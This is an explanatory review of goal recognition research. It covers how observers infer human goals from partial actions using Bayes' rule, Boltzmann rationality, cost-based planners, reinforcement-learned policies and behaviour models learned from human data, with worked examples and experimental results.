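# Recognising people's goals with models learned from human behaviour

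## What goal recognition is and what it assumes about people

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring which of several goals a person is pursuing after seeing only part of what they do. For example, a service robot might see someone take bread and a plastic box out of a cupboard and have to decide whether they are making breakfast or a packed lunch. Drivers face the same problem when they judge which exit the car ahead will take from a roundabout. The "actor" is the person or machine pursuing the goal, and the "observer" is the person or program trying to recognise it.

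Goal recognition has been part of artificial intelligence since the late 1970s. For most of that time, recognisers searched plan libraries, hand-built collections of the plans an actor might follow, for plans that fitted the observed actions. No library covers every possible plan. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (Treger and Kaminka, 2022) points out that even a toy world of stackable blocks allows infinitely many. From about 2009, a newer family of recognisers did without libraries. Given a model of the environment, these programs compute plans for each goal as needed and identify which goal would make the observed actions efficient. This only works if the actor takes the most efficient route to its goal, or something close to it, and people often don't. The alternative is to learn from records of human behaviour how people act on the way to their goals, or which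 goal their actions signal.

### The problem and its neighbours

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) defines a goal recognition problem by the states an environment can be in, the actions an actor can take there, a finite set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations. In a kitchen, a state records where every item is, an action moves or uses an item, and the candidate goals might be breakfast, dinner and a packed lunch. The observer knows the list of candidates but not which one the actor is pursuing.

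The observations cover only part of the actor's behaviour. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) treats them as an ordered subsequence of the full plan. Actions may be missing at any position, but the remaining ones keep their order. The observer outputs a single goal, a ranking, or a probability for each goal. Researchers usually count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first place. An observer can therefore score better by tying more goals for first place, unless researchers also check how many goals it returned.

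Goal recognition is easy to confuse with activity recognition and plan recognition. Activity recognition labels what a person is doing at the moment, typically from cameras or other sensors. *Action Graphs for Performing Goal Recognition Design on Human-Inhabited Environments* gives the example of switching on a kettle. Plan recognition infers both the goal and the sequence of past and future actions that leads to it. The tasks often form a pipeline, and *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) allows for an activity recogniser that supplies the goal recogniser with action labels. The boundaries between the tasks depend on the level of description. In *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) give the example of going to the bakery, which is an action for someone whose goal is to get bread, but the goal for someone who has just opened the front door to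 go there.

### Why an early answer is worth having

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) describes a kitchen robot that fetches the right utensils without interrupting the cook to ask. Smart homes and driver-assistance systems also need to anticipate people's goals. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues) adds controllers for above-elbow prosthetic arms and programs that infer a player's objective in a computer game. In nearly all of these applications, recognising the goal becomes less useful as the person gets closer to reaching it. For example, if the kitchen robot recognises that the cook is making breakfast only after the bowl is on the table, it is too late to help by fetching things.

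Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured the benefit of anticipating a person's goal. In their online experiment, 196 people worked with virtual robots to clear a screen of tasks, some of which needed both partners at once. One robot changed its plan only after the person had reached a task. Another inferred the person's next task from the movement of their avatar and replanned immediately. The anticipating robot finished about half a second sooner per round, and participants preferred it, although it was wrong about the person's goal in roughly 27% of time steps. Early guesses can therefore help even when they are often wrong. The experiment did not test how well the robot's model fitted human movement, because participants only clicked on a task and the software moved the avatar along a preset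 curve.

Goals are also hardest to recognise early, because paths to different goals often begin the same way. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, illustrate this with a pedestrian halfway across an intersection whose path and heading still fit two exits. A good observer should treat both exits as possible at that point, and committing to one is a mistake even if the guess later turns out right. Gusmão and colleagues tested a standard recogniser that counts landmarks (actions that any actor with a given goal must take at some point) on four benchmark domains with about 14 candidate goals per problem. It included the true goal among its top answers in 45% of problems when given a tenth of the actions, and in 99% when given all of them. The tenth was a random sample from the whole plan, so it could include a telltale late action that an observer of only the opening moves would not see. Some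 researchers instead redesign the environment so that goals become clear sooner. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) does this with models of imperfect actors and includes a test on people.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Most recognisers that output probabilities rest on one formula:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of each goal given the observed actions, which the observer wants to find. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of that goal before any action. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with that goal would act as observed. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every candidate goal and then scales the results to sum to one. If the next action depends only on the current state and the goal, the likelihood of a sequence is the product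 of the probabilities of its steps, and the observer can update its belief after every action.

The assumption that the actor is optimal comes from the likelihood, which is the probability of each action given each goal. A planner can provide these probabilities only for an actor that plans well. Bayes' rule itself does not require the actor to be efficient.

Suppose a man at a street corner is going to either a café or a library. The shortest route to the café is left and the shortest route to the library is right, and a wrong turn adds two blocks to either trip. If an observer assumes he always takes the shortest route, a left turn has likelihood one under "café" and zero under "library". After that one turn, the observer is certain he is going to the café, and no later evidence can change this because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. An influential planning-based recogniser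 from 2009 was similarly all-or-nothing. As Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi describe it, a goal explained the observations only if some optimal plan for it was compatible with them.

The prior also matters, and researchers tend to neglect it. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered surveyed the literature on recognisers that use a model of the environment and identified 20 assumptions, many of them unstated. The defaults include that all goals have equal priors, that the actor has a single goal that never changes, that the actor is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it, and that the actor shares the observer's model of the world, including its costs. They also found that researchers use key terms in two senses. "Noise" can mean a faulty record of something that never happened, or a real action that was inefficient. "Rational" can mean strictly optimal, or merely sensitive to cost. A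 recogniser described as robust to noise may therefore cope with bad sensors but still fail when people act inefficiently.

### Boltzmann rationality

The usual way to soften the optimal-agent assumption is to make better actions more probable without making worse ones impossible. Under Boltzmann rationality the probability of action a in state s, for an actor with goal g, is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

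where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. Q is the value of taking an action when pursuing g; for the man at the corner it could be minus the number of blocks he would still have to walk. The parameter β sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information and the observer's belief stays at the prior. As β goes to infinity the actor always picks the best action and the strict assumption returns.

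With β = 1, a two-block advantage makes the short way about 7.4 times as likely as the long way, which gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Starting from equal priors, a left turn now gives the café a probability of 0.88. If nine in ten of the man's walks end at the library, the same turn gives the café only 0.45. In both cases the library keeps some probability, so a later turn towards it can correct the inference.

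Researchers can fit β to data. Liu and colleagues, for example, estimated a value of 1.05 from the tasks people chose in a pilot study. This captures little about people, because β is then the only part of the model learned from their behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns reward models trained on people's choices between AI outputs, points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform random noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fall short of acting optimally.

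Suppose the man at the corner likes the canal, and on eight of ten trips to the library he turns left to walk along it. This is a systematic deviation, a departure from optimal behaviour that recurs in a pattern. If the priors are still equal and his café trips are unchanged, the correct probability that he is going to the café after a left turn is 0.52, barely better than chance. No value of β gets both destinations right, because left is the longer way to the library and the formula gives it a probability of at most one half for any β of zero or more. Lowering β brings the model closer to his library walks, but it also makes the model treat his café walks, and his choices at every other corner, as more random than they are.

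The man is inefficient, however, only by the observer's measure of cost, which counts blocks and ignores canals. Masters and Vered note that recognisers usually judge an actor by the observer's costs and not the actor's own. If the value function includes the canal, he is rational again. Other departures from rationality can be modelled too. *Human irrationality* (2021) models short-sightedness by changing how much future rewards count, and optimism by changing what the actor believes its actions will bring about. But somebody has to know about the canal in advance or find it in data.

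### Actors' goals and observers' judgements

Engineers who use Bayes' rule to infer goals want the observer to be right about the actor, while psychologists want a model that makes the same judgements as a human onlooker, including the mistakes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people understand each other's actions by inverting a model of planning. An earlier paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), compared such models with human judgements in two experiments. Agreement between the two is evidence about how the observer thinks, but it does not show that the person being watched plans optimally.

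Treger and Kaminka found that recognisers can identify a goal quickly and correctly without matching how people recognise goals. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects, along paths that ranged from straight to strongly curved, and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew the target. People were quickest on the two paths that kept farthest from the other object, one of which was straight and the other the most roundabout in the set. None of the rationality-based recognisers that Treger and Kaminka ran on a simulation of the same movements reproduced this pattern, yet on a nearly straight path, for example, all of them settled on the correct goal almost at once. Because the actor was a machine on a programmed course, the result is little evidence of whether such recognisers identify human actors' goals correctly.

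The distinction also matters for training data. A model can learn to recognise goals if the actors report them or the record shows where the actors ended up, but if annotators guess the goals from video, it learns to guess as they do.

### Four ways from actions to goals

Bayes' rule also sorts the competing approaches, which differ over which of its terms should come from human data.

Some researchers still derive the likelihood from a planner, but let inefficient actions lower a goal's probability without ruling it out. Boltzmann rationality is one way to do this. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) uses another, basing the likelihood on the difference in cost between plans for a goal that fit the observations and plans that do not.

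Others learn the likelihood from people by training a behaviour model, which predicts an actor's next action or whole path from the situation and the goal. They then apply Bayes' rule as before. Anschel and Keren train a network on recorded trajectories labelled with their destinations and test it on simulated robots, on pedestrians at real intersections and on vehicles at real roundabouts. Their method assumes that the actor is heading for one of the candidate goals, but not that it goes there efficiently. Elhadad and colleagues also learn from demonstrations, training one model per goal, but have tested this only on simulated actors.

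A program can learn a likelihood without any data from people. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi let a program explore the environment by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for reaching a given goal and nothing otherwise. The reward shrinks by a tenth with every step of delay, so the quickest route is worth most. The program learns to estimate how valuable each action is to an actor that acts optimally from then on. With this method, an expert doesn't have to describe the environment by hand, but the assumption about the actor stays the same. They stop training early, which makes the learned behaviour imperfect, but there is no reason to expect people to share the imperfections of a half-trained program.

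A direct classifier skips the likelihood and learns P(goal | actions) from action sequences labelled with goals. It needs no account of how actors choose, so it does not have to assume that they are rational, which *Goal recognition via model-based and model-free techniques* (2020) names as a key difference from planning. In practice, though, Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues found that recognisers trained on action sequences usually assume that those sequences are optimal, or at least rational. A classifier also learns the prior from its training data. If most of the training walks ended at the library, it will favour the library, and nobody can adjust that bias separately, as they could with an explicit P(goal).

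The remaining approach combines a planner with learned statistics. In *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, Wilken and Cohausz (2023) tested two planning-based recognisers on human subjects. Both had previously been tested only on perfectly rational artificial actors, and they performed poorly on humans. Wilken and Cohausz then added a classifier trained on observed behaviour. The combination performed better than either part alone, especially when only a few actions had been observed.

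## The case for keeping a rational-agent model and loosening it

Researchers keep the rational-agent model for practical reasons, though they know that people are often inefficient. A planner needs a description of the environment, a starting state and a list of goals, but no recordings of anyone's behaviour. If a hospital opens a new wing, engineers can add it to the map and the recogniser will work there on the first day, whereas a model trained on how people walked through the old building may need new recordings. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make this argument for reward-based models in general, which they say can predict people accurately in new environments with little data, as long as people there act close to optimally. Collecting and cleaning recordings takes a long time, and what a model learns from them in one environment may not transfer to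 another.

A planner's answer is also easy to check. For each goal it returns a plan with a cost, so an airport guard can see that a gate was ranked last because a traveller heading there would have walked 300 metres out of the way. When the recogniser gets a goal wrong, an engineer can find out whether the map, the costs or the assumption about the actor was wrong.

### The cost-difference method

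The best-known recogniser of this kind is the one Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, set out how it works on a map. For each goal, the program asks a planner for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order, and for the cheapest plan that does not. The cost difference, Δ, is the cost of the plan that fits the observations minus the cost of the plan that doesn't. A large Δ means that the observed actions would be a detour on the way to that goal. The likelihood is then

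P(actions | goal) ∝ exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The parameter β works as it does in Boltzmann rationality, and Ramírez and Geffner's code sets it to 1.

Suppose an observer sees a woman walk past a newsstand on her way to either the station or the museum, each ten blocks from where she started. Several ten-block routes lead to the station and one of them passes the newsstand, so Δ is 0. The shortest route to the museum past the newsstand takes twelve blocks and the shortest route that avoids it takes ten, so Δ is 2. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.50 for the station and 0.12 for the museum. If the priors are equal, scaling these to sum to one gives probabilities of 0.81 for the station and 0.19 for the museum.

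Δ is negative when the observed action lies on the only best route to a goal. For the man at the street corner, a left turn is the only short way to the café and adds two blocks to the library trip. Δ is therefore −2 for the café and 2 for the library, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the same as under Boltzmann rationality.

The method assumes that a plan is less probable the higher its cost. It lets the lowest-cost, or best, plan stand for all the others, because adding up the probabilities of every plan could take too long. It still needs two planner calls per goal, repeated after every new observation if the observer wants a running estimate. Masters and Sardina tested a shortcut for maps, which replaces the best plan that avoids the observations with the best plan of any kind. This took less than half the time. The shortcut ranks the goals in the same order as the original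 formula unless the observations lie on a best route to several goals and on the only best route to one of them. In that case, the original formula ranks that one goal above the others, while the shortcut leaves them tied.

Masters and Sardina also proved that, on a map, the ranking of goals depends only on how far each goal is from the person's current location and how far it was from the start. The shortest route to a goal through the observed points is made up of the route so far and the shortest route from the latest point to the goal. The distance so far is the same for every goal, so it can't affect their order. Masters and Sardina present this as a saving, since airport staff who know where a traveller came in and where they are now can rank the gates as well as staff who followed them the whole way. But the ranking also ignores how the traveller got there, including any habits that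 might have revealed the goal.

### Goal mirroring

Vered, Kaminka and colleagues designed goal mirroring, from 2016 onwards, for observers that must update their estimate while the actor is moving. The name refers to the way people put themselves in another person's position to work out what they are doing. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give its score as a ratio:

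score(goal) = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan through the observations

A goal scores 1 if the actor's path to it is perfectly efficient, and the score falls as the detour grows. In the newsstand example, the station scores 10/10 and the museum 10/12, so their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. These are much closer together than the probabilities the cost-difference method gives.

Most of the saving comes from reusing earlier work. The program computes the best plan for each goal once, at the start. After each observation it extends the recorded path and plans only the remaining stretch, which takes one planner call per goal. It can also drop a goal if the actor turns away from it by more than a set angle. It never has to find a plan that avoids the observations. That requirement makes little sense for continuous movement, because a path a millimetre to one side avoids them and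 is almost as good. The program's designers chose the ratio because it had matched human judgements of intent better than two alternatives, and did not derive it from Bayes' rule.

Researchers still build on these cost-based scores. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores how efficiently the observed actions use resources towards each goal, and counts optimal plans as the most rational. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) replaces the difference in cost with a statistical difference between the observations and what an observer would expect from estimated solution paths to the goal. Both treat efficient progress towards a goal as evidence for it.

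### Programs that learn to reach each goal

Someone has to write the model that a planner uses, which may be impractical for a complicated environment. GRAQL (Amado and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by learning, through trial and error, a table for each goal that records the value of every action in every state. It then recognises a goal by comparing the observed actions with each table. It can either add up the values of the observed actions or turn the table into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and measure how far the observed actions diverge from that policy.

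Amado and colleagues compared GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method on stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and movement on a grid, with four candidate goals per problem. They used the F-score, which combines how many of the returned goals were right with how often the true goal was among them, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over different amounts of missing data, the divergence version of GRAQL scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.88 in the three domains, and the planner scored 0.67, 0.56 and 0.75. The planner nearly always returned the true goal, but often returned other goals tied with it. When the experimenters added two wrong steps and the two needed to undo them, the planner scored higher than the divergence version in two of the three domains.

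*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) introduced DRACO, which replaces the tables with neural networks so that it can work from images and with continuous movements, such as a robot arm's. DRACO trains one policy per goal in a simulator, with a reward that rises as the actor gets closer to the goal. It then measures the average gap between what the observed actor did and what each policy would have done in the same state. Training took about 14 minutes on average, compared with more than 18 hours for GRAQL, and recognition took about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for the planner.

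DRACO's accuracy depended on the map. On an open grid with two goals, DRACO had a perfect F-score with a tenth of the observations, while the planner scored 0.67 because it rated the two goals equally every time. On a map with lava to avoid, DRACO scored 0.60 and the planner 0.87. The observed actors were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so these results don't measure how well DRACO recognises people's goals.

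Both programs learn how to reach a goal rather than how people reach it, so a fully trained policy describes an efficient actor. Nageris and colleagues reply that their policies need not be optimal, because each only has to resemble the actor's behaviour towards its own goal more than the actor's behaviour towards any other goal.

The man who likes the canal shows why this condition is not enough. A policy trained to reach the library turns right. He turns right on 20% of his library walks and 12% of his café walks, so the library policy resembles his library walks more than his café walks. The café policy turns left, and he turns left more often on his way to the café, so the condition holds for both goals. Yet on eight of ten library walks he first turns left, as the café policy does, and DRACO would name the café. Elhadad and colleagues, who train policies on demonstrations instead, found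 that GRAQL and DRACO did better only with perfect demonstrations or very few goals.

A 2026 successor, *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi), trains a single network instead of a separate model for every goal. The network takes as input a candidate goal and a guess at which actors are working together. In a block-stacking test with about 7.2 million combinations of teams and goals, the search found the same best answer as checking every combination, in less than half the time. But the network still learns from reward, so the method makes the same assumption about the actors as its predecessor.

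### When the actor seems irrational

The cost-difference formula already tolerates some inefficiency, but it becomes more confident when an actor wastes effort whatever its goal, for example by walking in circles. Masters and Sardina proved this in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, although they expected a good recogniser to become less sure. In one example on a small grid, a walker sets off towards a goal and then keeps looping back to the same cell. With β = 0.1, the probability of that goal rises from 0.42 on the first visit to the cell to 0.48 by the tenth.

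The newsstand example shows why. Suppose the observer sees the woman walk in circles for ten blocks before she passes the newsstand. Δ becomes 10 for the station and 12 for the museum, and the station's probability rises from 0.81 to 0.88. It rises because the 1 in the formula's denominator lowers the better goal's score when Δ is near zero but hardly matters when Δ is large, so the two-block gap between the goals has its full effect.

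Goal mirroring fails differently, by increasingly favouring the goal farthest from the start. If an actor wastes forty blocks, a goal that was ten blocks away scores 10/50 and one that was twenty blocks away scores 20/60, so the farther goal gains because its ratio shrinks more slowly.

Their remedy combines the two methods. They measure how rational the actor has been so far by the highest goal-mirroring score of any goal, and raise that score to a chosen power to set β. They also drop the 1 from the denominator, so that the likelihood becomes proportional to exp(−βΔ). If the woman walks directly, the measure is 1 and the station's probability is 0.88. After ten wasted blocks, the measure is 0.5, which gives a β of 0.25 with a power of two, and the station's probability falls to 0.62. On the grid, the probability of the looping walker's apparent goal falls from 0.98 on the first visit to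 0.34 on the tenth, barely above the one-in-three chance of a random guess.

This makes a recogniser less likely to be confidently wrong about someone who is drunk, lost or deliberately misleading. It doesn't help when someone's inefficient route to one goal looks like an efficient route to another. When the man at the corner turns left for the canal, he is on the best route to the café, so the measure stays at 1 and the revised formula gives the café a probability of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.52. Masters and Sardina also proved that their adjustment never changes the order of the goals, so if the recogniser ranks the wrong goal first, the adjustment can only make it less confident in that goal.

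### Modelling mistakes

A different approach is to model how people go wrong. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of an actor that can make errors at three levels. It may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" when it means "pear". It may plan only a few steps ahead, carry out that partial plan and then plan again. It may also do something it did not intend, such as dropping a block. The observer uses Bayes' rule as before, with likelihoods that allow for all three kinds of error.

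Allowing for actors that plan only a few steps ahead matters most when an actor makes its own goal impossible. In one puzzle, an actor wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck. Human observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it could no longer get there. A Boltzmann-rational model shifted towards a yellow gem as the likely goal, because that was the only gem still within reach without a key. The cost-difference method is even further off. It gives the red gem a probability of zero, because no plan that includes the observed actions reaches it.

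Across 16 such sequences, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. It did slightly worse than simpler models on sequences where the only errors were slips in carrying out an action. The experiment shows that human observers expect others to be short-sighted. Because Alanqary and colleagues designed the sequences to include particular mistakes, it doesn't show how often real people make them, or whether the model would recognise real people's goals correctly.

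*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies a related idea to robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations. It allows for limited rationality both in the choice of steps and in the movements that carry them out. It infers a short program that describes what the demonstrator was trying to do, rather than choosing from a fixed list of goals.

### Routes that are nearly the same

Boltzmann rationality can also mispredict people who are perfectly efficient. If there is one good route on the left of an obstacle and an equally good one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With two more routes on the right that are almost identical to the existing one, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although the walker's real choice has hardly changed.

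Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this online by showing people routes across a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this second group, Boltzmann rationality predicted 23%, while the researchers' own model, LESS, predicted 47.5%. LESS divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, so near-duplicates share their probability instead of adding to it. The analysis included only 37 people from the second group, and each made a single choice, but the Boltzmann prediction was clearly too low.

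An error like this can distort inferences about goals whenever the likelihood is calculated over whole routes. If a hundred similar paths lead to a goal, each has a low probability, so seeing someone take one of them counts as weaker evidence for that goal than it should. Bobu and colleagues found the same effect when they inferred preferences from demonstrations. In simulations, LESS inferred preferences better when the simulated people chose as LESS predicts, and worse when they chose as the Boltzmann model predicts. With real demonstrations on a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent answers from one person's demonstration in some tasks, but less consistent answers when the researchers pooled all 12 people. The cost-difference method largely avoids the problem because it considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind.

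### Predicting from a person's own quirks

None of these changes lets an observer learn that a particular person always goes the long way round. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed reward still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as an independent random draw that depends only on the current state and the goal.

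Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The Boltzmann policy distribution initially gives efficient policies higher probability but leaves many imperfect ones possible. Each observed action raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it. After a person takes route A for four days, policies that take route A are the most probable, so the model predicts A on the fifth day, even though nobody specified in advance what the person's quirk might be.

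There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current state and a vector of random numbers, and each vector produces a different policy. Training rewards both performance on the task and variety among the policies. The researchers then sample 50,000 policies, let each one act in the environment, and train a second network on the results to predict the next action from everything an actor has done so far. This requires a simulator and a known reward, but no human data.

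They tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each lasted about three minutes, or roughly 1,200 time steps. The task was to predict a player's next action from the actions so far. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behavioural cloning, in which a model learns from recorded pairs of situation and action. The cloned model was trained on other games in the same kitchen, while the policy distribution adapted only to the game in progress.

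The comparison with random guessing is weaker evidence against Boltzmann rationality than it seems, because players did nothing in most time steps and a model can score well by predicting that they will continue to do nothing. This is why a version with no information about the game's purpose appeared to rival behavioural cloning. When the researchers removed the idle steps, Boltzmann rationality improved, but the policy distribution and behavioural cloning still did better. On the remaining steps, the policy distribution predicted the right action slightly less often than behavioural cloning.

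Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train a robot partner, and tested the partners over 1,000 games from each starting position with a simulated human player trained on human recordings. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but did not always match those trained with a cloned model. Giving the partner a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. This is surprising, because the policy distribution's main advantage is that past actions help to predict later ones. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with a memory may be harder to train.

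These experiments measured action prediction and collaboration, not goal recognition. The goal was always to deliver soup, and the model was given that goal. A recogniser would have to infer the goal and the person's quirks together. If a commuter sets off along route A, that could be an odd way to get to the office or a sensible way to get to the gym. The recogniser can only distinguish these two explanations if it has data on where some of the earlier walks ended.

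### The deviations nobody thought of

The main objection to loosening a rational model is that the loosened model covers only the deviations its designer thought of. Elhadad and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or her workplace to the south-east. She can reach the shop equally quickly by going north first or east first, but she always goes north first to walk through a park. One day she walks east. A recogniser that assumes optimal behaviour assigns both destinations the same probability, but anyone who knew her habits would expect her to be going to work.

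Most of the changes above don't help here, because she wastes no steps, makes no mistakes and isn't choosing between near-identical routes. As with the canal, a designer could add parks to the costs only after learning of her preference. Some researchers do test their recognisers against preferences the observer doesn't know. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the actor follows the best route on a private map of costs, and often looks inefficient to the observer. But a program generated those maps, and they may not reflect what people care about.

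Test data can hide the same weakness when a planner generates the observed behaviour, because the actors' choices then largely fit a planning-based recogniser's assumptions. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses this by using planners that return several plans for each goal. The resulting behaviour is more varied, but it still comes from planners.

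Defenders of the rational model can reply that the Boltzmann policy distribution does not need a list of quirks. It would learn the woman's preference for the park after a few walks to the shop, just as it learns the commuter's preference for route A. This is a good answer to the objection that a designer must anticipate every habit, but it gives up part of the original advantage, because the observer now needs records of this woman's earlier walks and where they ended. Still, a few of her walks may be enough, rather than a large collection from many people. Laidlaw and Dragan also acknowledge that their model assumes people are close to optimal and may fail for someone who is far from it.

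The objection applies to learned models too, since they can only reproduce habits that appear in their training data. A model trained on walkers in a city without canals has no basis for predicting that someone will take a detour to walk beside one. In a new city, a planner with a map can at least find the short routes, and a reasonable first guess is that a stranger will take one of them.

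## The case for learning how people act and then inferring the goal

When records exist of where people went and how they got there, an observer can use them instead of a planner to predict how people act. Researchers first train a behaviour model on records of people whose goals they know, so that it gives the probability of each action in a given situation for a given goal. The observer then watches someone whose goal is unknown, uses the model to find the probability of each action under every candidate goal, and uses these probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

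Take the woman who likes to walk to the shop through the park. If the observer assumes only that she takes a shortest route, a first step east has a probability of 0.5 on the way to the shop, where the alternative is north, and 0.5 on the way to work, where the alternative is south, so it gives no evidence either way. Now suppose records of her earlier walks show that she set off east on one in ten trips to the shop and on half of her trips to work. With equal priors, the probability that she is going to work after one step east is

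(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.83

This works even if nobody knows about the park. The likelihood only has to match how often she does something, whatever her reasons, so the method can learn habits that no designer thought of, as long as they appear in the records. The prior is also separate from the behaviour model, so if she goes to the shop more often at weekends, the observer can raise the prior for the shop without changing the model.

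Counting works poorly when there are few records. If all ten recorded walks to the shop began north, east has an observed frequency of zero, so a single step east would rule out the shop permanently. A common remedy is to add one imaginary walk in each of the four directions to the records for each destination. A step east then has a probability of 1/14 on the way to the shop and, if five of ten recorded walks to work began east, 6/14 on the way to work. After a step east, the probability that the person is going to work rises to 0.86, and the shop remains possible.

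Learned habits can also change which moments are worth watching. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has a bank of policies for each goal, each representing one way a person might pursue it. When the robot sees an action, it averages the probabilities that each goal's policies give that action, then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's goal. An action is informative only where the policies for different goals give different action probabilities, so the robot tries to steer the person towards such places. One of the paper's measures of this difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. At the woman's front door, it is 0.5 if we assume she takes the shortest route and 0.9 if we use her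 recorded habits.

The calculation is the same whether the policies come from a planner, a programmer or recorded behaviour. But the average gives every policy for a goal the same weight at each step, however well that policy has predicted the person so far. If the bank of policies for reaching the shop includes one that seeks out parks and one that avoids them, the robot doesn't learn which better describes the person it is watching. The Boltzmann policy distribution does adjust to the person's behaviour so far.

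The two-stage method is older than the current interest in imitation learning. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) applied it to pedestrians. It used a learned model of how people move towards each goal, started with equal priors over the goals, and used the resulting goal probabilities to predict where each person in the crowd would walk next. Epperlein, Monteil and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Classifier for Route Prediction with Markov Chains*, did the same for car journeys, using models in which the next road depends only on the current one. Their predictions were highly accurate, but the data were synthetic. They also cite a set of real driving records in which 60% of trips were repeats, which suggests that a driver's past trips often include the one the observer is trying to predict.

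Real records have gaps, for example when a phone loses its GPS signal for a few blocks. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models that learn people's routes and activities, recommends keeping several possible paths when the observations fit more than one. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer then adds up, for each goal, the probabilities of all the paths that could fill the gap. Filling the gap with the shortest path would reintroduce the optimal-agent assumption where the observer has no data.

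### A behaviour model trained on 160 people

Simple counts help only when the same person faces the same choice again. To predict what people will do somewhere new, a model has to learn patterns that hold across places or people. In *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on people navigating small grids. An earlier version of their paper, *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, describes the experiment in detail.

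The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them about $16 an hour. Each person played 15 navigation games on a six-by-six grid, moving up, down, left or right from a start cell to a goal cell, with the start, goal and blocked cells placed at random. Each grid had two candidate goals, but players saw only the one they had to reach, and the other looked like a blocked cell. Because the researchers assigned the goals, they knew every label was correct. But the grid had nothing like the woman's park, so players had little reason to show the kind of habit that makes her walks informative.

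The researchers trained a four-layer neural network to predict a player's next move from the layout of the grid. They used about 70,000 decisions from 160 players for training, about 8,800 from another 20 players for tuning, and about the same number from the last 20 players for testing. On the test set, the network predicted the next move correctly 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that assumes people take the shortest path. None of the test players had contributed to the training data, so the network must have learned something that people have in common.

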